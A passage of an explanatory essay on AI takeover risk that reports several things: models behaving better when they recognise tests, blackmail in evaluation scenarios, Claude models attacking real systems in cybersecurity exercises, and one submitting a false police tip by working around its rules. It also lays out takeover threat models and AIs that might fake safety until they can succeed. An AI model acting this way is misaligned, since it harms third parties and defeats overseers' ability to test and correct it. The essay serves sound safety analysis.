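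If the model's conclusion about whether the situation was real caused the difference, and the model recognizes 90% of a developer's tests, those tests would show a blackmail rate of about 11%, while the rate in situations it took to be real would be 55%. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached in each run. The runs in which it called the situation real may also have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

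Developers had similar trouble with later models. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not report full results for these scenarios because the model so often recognized them as tests. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic described this effect as moderate and did not think it hid important problems.

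A model might also behave worse because it treats a real situation as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. Anthropic first thought the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

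To test this, the researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, partway through the exercise with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because the researchers changed the evidence themselves, this test is a better guide to cause than sorting runs by what a model concluded. The result suggests that the model's claim to be in a simulation was partly a justification for continuing.

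Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization. An internal research model decided that it had reached a copy of the entire internet and stopped once it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it continued.

Anthropic saw no sign of behavior this severe in its tests before release. None of those tests included an exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. In a later simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might do serious harm less often in a real one.

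Practice can therefore mislead developers in either direction. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test will look safer than it is, and one that is careless because it recognizes a simulation will look more dangerous than it is. A developer who doesn't know which effect is larger can't correct for them.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes further incidents on real websites. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages they could fetch. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than those it analyzed in September.

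In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted an anonymous tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

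The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model appears to have followed the rules but not their purpose, which was presumably to avoid affecting anyone outside the test.

Anthropic explains most of these cases as "persistence", which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes as Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. A model can do this on a website it correctly recognizes as real, so these cases do not necessarily show that the models mistook real websites for part of a test. Anthropic thinks Claude wrote the police tip only as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

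That explanation could hold even if the model didn't think the police site was fake. The task used live websites as practice material, so the model could have filled in the form as an exercise without considering whether anybody would read it. The October report therefore doesn't establish that a mistaken belief about testing caused these actions. The evidence for such a belief comes from September, and even in that case Anthropic doubts that it explains what Claude Mythos 5 did.

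The tip is also an example of an outcome that arrives after scoring ends. The model submitted it on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. It did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, but a reward given at the end of the run could not have accounted for any effect on the police. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that tests had also led to 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic has since changed how it runs its evaluations.

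### A first attempt made of familiar parts

People sometimes succeed at something nobody has done before because they have practiced nearly all of it. About two weeks before the first Moon landing in 1969, flight controllers in Houston rehearsed a descent in which the spacecraft's computer showed a 1201 alarm. One of them called off the simulated landing, and the team later concluded that the abort was unnecessary. They then worked out which alarms required an abort. When a closely related alarm, 1202, appeared during the real descent, they told the astronauts to continue.

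The controllers had made the mistake in a rehearsal, where it did no harm, and the real problem was similar enough for the lesson to apply. The alarm came while there was still time to respond, and the crew could have abandoned the landing and returned to orbit. The controllers also had the same goal in the rehearsal as in the landing, and they had good reason to take the rehearsal seriously.

Skill is most likely to carry over to a single attempt that has these features. Forecasting has some of them, since a new question usually combines familiar considerations and a forecaster can revise an estimate as news comes in. A surgeon's first operation on a rare tumor may have some too, if most of the steps are the same as in common operations.

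Transfer is less likely if a small difference separates safety from disaster, because the theorems' assumption of local generalization then gives little protection. Castle Bravo's designers saw no sign of trouble from its lithium-7 before the explosion. A skilled agent may also have learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the practice tasks. If so, its skill makes the failure worse.

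The real attempt may also present an opportunity that never arose in practice. An employee who has handled small amounts of cash honestly for years has never had the chance to take ten million dollars and disappear. Their record is good evidence about their honesty with small sums, but it can't show what they would do with ten million dollars, and they might steal it the first time they have the chance. A developer can stage such an opportunity for an AI system, but the test is informative only if the system acts as it would if the opportunity were real.

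## What does the limit mean for an AI takeover and for preventing one?

No AI system has ever taken over the world, so no training process has rewarded one for doing so. An AI that attempted a takeover would depend on skills it had learned from other tasks. Its developers would also have to rely on skills learned elsewhere, because nobody has practiced controlling a system that could take over if it tried.

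### Why training favors short tasks

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman question a common picture of AI takeover, in which a system defeats humanity with a long and elaborate plan. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science. But they are doubtful about plans that unfold over years and involve huge numbers of people, partly because of how reinforcement learning works.

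Suppose an agent receives a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt reaches the reward is $(1-p)^H$. If $p$ is 1%, the chances for 100 and 1,000 steps are

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\% \qquad\qquad 0.99^{1{,}000} \approx 0.004\%$$

With 100 steps, more than a third of the attempts earn a reward. With 1,000 steps, the agent needs about 23,000 attempts to succeed once. A simulator running one attempt per second would finish them in less than seven hours, but if each attempt took a year in the real world, they would take 23,000 years.

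Resets greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose it can save its position after every 100 steps and return there after a dead end. Each block of 100 steps then takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the agent gets through all ten blocks in about 27. Barak and Edelman think this partly explains the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. It could try a move, see what followed, then go back to the same position and try another. A company or a government can't be returned to an earlier state like this.

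They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks. They also doubt that a system could make up the difference by learning on the job. By their estimate, a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. At the worker's rate, that would take 500,000 years. (Barak and Edelman write 5 million, apparently a slip.)

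Training on short tasks also affects what goals a system is likely to learn. An AI that writes code and the tests for its later code could accept a low score for writing a faulty test, then pass that test easily on every later task. But training that scores each task separately does not reinforce this strategy.

Barak and Edelman point to a similar case in GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting one token at a time. GPT-3 doesn't write "blah" again and again, though a model that maximized its total score over a long passage might. The first few would be poor predictions, but after about ten, another "blah" would be easy to predict.

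Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if somebody built an AI with long-term goals that was also much more powerful than AI with only short-term goals. Otherwise, a malicious AI with long-term goals would face people using short-term AI for engineering, security and monitoring. They imagine two companies competing, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

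They doubt that the AI executive would have a large advantage, because nobody can predict the distant future well. A better weather model can greatly improve a forecast for next week but hardly improves one for three months away. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they would expect executives to come from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is weak evidence about AI, since human scores cover a narrow range and companies don't choose their executives by examination.

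### Could long plans come from short training?

The figure of 23,000 attempts is right only if the chance of a dead end at each step stays at 1% however much the agent learns. If practice on 100-step tasks lowers it to 0.1%, then 37% of attempts will survive 1,000 steps, and the agent can start learning from those. It could keep moving on to longer tasks in this way, provided that what it learns on short tasks carries over to somewhat longer ones.

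People already plan projects that take too long to practice. Someone planning a railway that will take thirty years to build can't build a hundred of them first to learn which habits work, so they combine what they learned on shorter projects with what they have read and worked out. Language models' forecasting results suggest that they may be able to do the same.

The argument about goals has a similar weakness. Barak and Edelman claim that short training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal goes along with scoring well. But a goal can be dangerous without appearing in every system. It may also not lower a model's score during training, as with Carlsmith's imagined model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. Barak and Edelman concede that a long-term goal could arise by accident, though they expect preventing this to be easier than giving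 a deliberate long-term planner the right goals.

A commenter on their essay objected that an AI would need only one long plan that gave it a significant advantage. Even if nearly all such plans are useless because the world is unpredictable, a capable planner might find an exception. It might also choose a plan that depends on few predictions, such as gaining money and computing power first and deciding later how to use them.

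### What tasks of days show about plans of years

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. It has since led to large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time for tasks that the curve predicts the AI will complete in half of its attempts.

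METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, task length would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

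The pace of growth in time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that shift equals about four months of progress.

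Doublings in task length may not all be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 20-month extrapolation assumes the trend will hold for a further fiftyfold increase.

Even so, these results are evidence against a strong version of the exponential argument. If every step carried the same risk of a dead end, the time horizon would be inversely proportional to that risk, so each doubling of the horizon would mean developers had halved the risk. Dead ends have evidently not kept AI from succeeding at tasks that take people days.

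Failures also don't seem to come from an equal risk at every step. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If every step had carried the same small risk, it would have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at nearly every task. Many of the tasks apparently contained something it could not do. A takeover plan might also contain something the AI can't do, and the AI might not find out until it reached that part.

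The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI can pursue a plan. A model might finish in a few hours what would take a programmer a week, but a plan that depends on winning an election has to wait for the election. METR's standard tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR runs each task six times, and a failure in one run doesn't affect the others. In a takeover, the AI would have no such instructions or scoring, and people would react to what it did.

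A takeover might also require a success rate above 50%. If every step carried the same risk of failure, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

Horizons seem to be shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal puts the actual horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation method, or from company tasks that no one could have completed.

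Tasks that require judgment are probably closest to what Barak and Edelman had in mind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Barak and Edelman's account, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good.

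The gap may be closing, however. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

### The developers' critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that developers face an attempt they cannot repeat. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that people can gather plenty of information from AI systems too weak to kill everyone. But they then have to succeed on the first critical try with a system that could. (A critical try is an attempt whose failure removes the chance of another.)

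In May 2026, Yudkowsky published a longer essay about what he calls irretrievability. He uses space probes to explain why neither a repair mechanism nor earlier experience makes such a problem ordinary.

Nobody could go to Mars to fix the Viking 1 lander, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked on the surface for six years, they sent an update to help its aging battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They could have fixed many other kinds of software error by radio, but after this one the lander could no longer receive a correction, and they never regained contact.

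Developers who plan to correct an AI after releasing it are in a similar position, because they can fix an error only if it leaves them able to change the AI. Unlike Viking, an AI might also interfere with those corrections on purpose.

NASA launched Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in September 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the fuel lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity, so, as with Castle Bravo, the preparations missed a mechanism that emerged in the real attempt.

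Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because they understand far less about how their systems work. He compares them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict what a new one would do. He also expects a bigger change between a system that can't take over and one that can than between a test chamber and space.

Developers can run the same model through thousands of trials before they release it, whereas NASA could not fly Mars Observer to Mars even once for practice. How much those trials help depends on how closely they resemble the real situation.

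### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that developers have to get the first critical try right with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before it. Christiano rejects the second claim and expects ordinary trial and error to teach developers a lot.

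Sam Marks, also an alignment researcher, points out that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. If developers catch a clumsy attempt, they can study what caused it, change the training and test again. Carlsmith similarly suggests that developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover that has no chance of success.

Carlsmith also argues that a critical try isn't necessarily worrying. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but the chance is tiny. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough, as they did for the Moon landing. A critical try is dangerous when failure is fairly likely and no safe practice is similar enough.

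These replies were to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. In the 2026 essay, he says that people learn from experiments and survivable failures, and that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner without the lessons of earlier probes. He asks whether developers will learn *enough*.

He also objects to treating small attempts as attempts at the whole project. A shoe company can try many designs, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before their money runs out.

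The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of what developers learn from survivable failures will still apply when failure is no longer survivable. Nobody has measured this, and the answer depends largely on when the important failures first appear. If AI systems begin to deceive people while developers still catch 90% of the attempts, developers might study hundreds of cases before any system is capable of a takeover. But if a system deceives people only when it can get away with it, developers will see no deception from it before the critical try.

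The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's progress against blackmail is the kind of learning Christiano expects, but the company had not anticipated the break-ins it reported in September 2026, and it could study them only because they were survivable.

### How AI systems could become able to take over

Developers might avoid some critical tries altogether. Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position in which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

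| Kind of advantage | How a takeover could happen | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI succeeds without help from other AI systems | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AI systems agree to act together | Relying less on AI for defense, or stopping the systems from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power separately at about the same time | Avoiding conditions that tempt many systems at once |
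| Long-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power separately over a longer period | Noticing and reversing each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks the world should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage, but people may need AI to do this. If one AI is a superhuman hacker, defending against it may require another that is just as good at security. This protects people only as long as the defender does not join the attacker, so preventing a unilateral advantage can create a coordination advantage.

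AI systems would not need an agreement to attempt a takeover at around the same time. A war or natural disaster might give many systems the same opportunity at once, or one system's attempt might encourage others.

This complicates Barak and Edelman's picture of a long-term planner competing against people who have short-term AI to help them. The short-term AI makes people stronger only if it keeps working for them. Barak and Edelman would answer that a system with only short-term goals has no reason to seek a takeover. The arrangement then depends on the developers knowing that the AI's goals really are short-term.

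### From safe to dangerous situations

If a critical try does come, developers have to predict how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to cause a catastrophe. In a separate essay, Carlsmith calls such a situation a "dangerous input". Developers can safely train and test the AI only on other inputs, so they must rely on its good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the central difficulty in giving advanced AI safe motives.

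He starts from an AI that reliably follows instructions wherever developers can safely test it. Getting that far requires accurate ways to judge what it does. Developers also have to make sure it isn't just pretending to be safe, and then find out whether anything else about dangerous situations would make it stop following instructions. The instructions must also rule out a takeover, and he expects writing such instructions to be relatively easy.

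Developers can tolerate some errors in getting the AI to follow instructions, because a model that has learned to cheat on coding tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance. Developers have much less room for error with a model that fakes good behavior to reach a dangerous situation. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part, because a model that fakes well enough behaves in tests just as a safe one would. Developers may need to examine the model's internal workings to tell the difference.

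Developers can still practice making the kind of prediction they will need. Suppose a team trains an AI on tasks in which it controls up to $100. The team then predicts what the AI will do with $10,000 in a sealed simulation. It repeats this with other models and other kinds of change, and all 40 of its predictions are correct. The team's true error rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. The team also has to assume that the change from a simulated opportunity to a real one is like the changes it has practiced on.

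Developers have some large advantages over psychologists who study people. They can put an AI in a huge variety of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how different training would have changed its behavior. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where we would trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a person if either had a chance to take over. But that is a low standard, since few of us would want to give any person that chance.

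These advantages shrink as AI becomes more capable. A system that is extremely good at manipulating people may be dangerous even to talk to, so there are fewer situations in which anyone can safely test it. An AI's work may also become too difficult to judge. For example, Carlsmith asks whether a huge team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory.

Success with the first dangerous situation would be good evidence for the developers' methods, but the developers would then build stronger systems. If each new generation carried a 2% risk of takeover, the chance of avoiding a takeover through 50 generations would be about 36%. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each generation, that chance would be about 96%. The risk might fall because developers could use the AI systems they had already made safe to help with the next generation.

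### Does the limit bind both sides?

If developers find it hard to succeed on one attempt, an AI that has never practiced a takeover should find it hard too. Its plan could contain an error that destroys the means of recovering from it, as the Viking update did. It could not ask anyone who had done this before, and its opponents might react in ways it had never encountered in training. This is a good reason to expect many attempts to fail, especially early ones. But the two sides differ in several ways that could make the AI's task easier or harder than the developers'.

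In a contest, each side only has to do better than the other, so an opponent's mistakes can make up for its own. A probe's engineers have no opponent whose mistakes could make up for theirs. Yudkowsky's essay also discusses the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days to get through, enough time for them to respond. In May 1940, German troops came through faster than expected, and France surrendered the next month. France had only one chance to stop this invasion, but the German plan that succeeded was also untested.

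The structure of a contest can favor one side even if both are equally error-prone. If an AI's plan has 20 stages and the AI has a 90% chance of getting through each, it will get through all 20 about 12% of the time. Now suppose any one of 20 security weaknesses would be enough for a takeover, and people have a 90% chance of having fixed each. They will have fixed all 20 about 12% of the time, which leaves the AI an 88% chance of having a way in. Both calculations assume that the successes are independent. Barak and Edelman have the sequence of stages in mind, while many people who worry about hacking imagine something closer to the 20 weaknesses.

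A failed takeover attempt might not be the last. If people permanently lose control, they can't try again, but if an AI fails and its developers delete it, other AI systems will still exist and could make their own attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds stays below 10%, however many there are. But they might not learn that much, because they might not recognize a failed attempt or might fix only the weakness that the AI exploited. Later AI systems could also read about the failure and learn from it.

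An individual AI might still regard its own attempt as final. If it expects people to delete it after a failure, it has a reason to wait until it is likely to succeed. Developers would then not see the clumsy early attempts that Marks hopes they can learn from. But waiting is risky for the AI, because developers might retrain or replace it first.

Developers can also learn about an AI in ways it can't learn about them, by copying it, staging thousands of chances for it to misbehave and resetting it each time. But they train AI on skills that would be useful in a takeover, such as finding security flaws, and they may not understand what it has learned.

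Speed determines which side can learn during a takeover attempt. Once German troops were through the Ardennes, France knew where its defenses were weak but had no time to build new ones. An AI that works much faster than people might try a thousand ways into a computer network before anyone noticed the first. It would get feedback from each try, while the people defending the network would experience them all as a single event. The AI would lose much of this advantage in any part of a plan that had to wait for factories, elections or human decisions.

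In a gradual takeover, both the AI and people would get more feedback, so the limit on trial-and-error learning would be less of an obstacle for either. The AI would find out fairly quickly whether its methods of gaining money or influence worked, without needing a long plan. People would have more chances to notice what was happening and reverse it, though much would depend on whether they used those chances while they still could.

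In a sudden takeover, each side depends on generalization. The AI has to assume that skills it learned in training will work against people trying to stop it. Developers have to assume that the good behavior they saw in testing will continue when the AI has a real chance to take over, or that their defenses will work if it misbehaves.

An AI's skills can carry over to new situations without its good behavior, as with the CoinRun agents that still avoided obstacles but ran past the coin. An AI like that could be both able and willing to take over. If its good behavior carried over too, it would be able to take over but would not try. If neither carried over, it might try and fail. If lack of practice is a reason to expect an AI's first takeover attempt to fail, it is also a reason to doubt that safety methods nobody has tried on an AI able to take over would work the first time.
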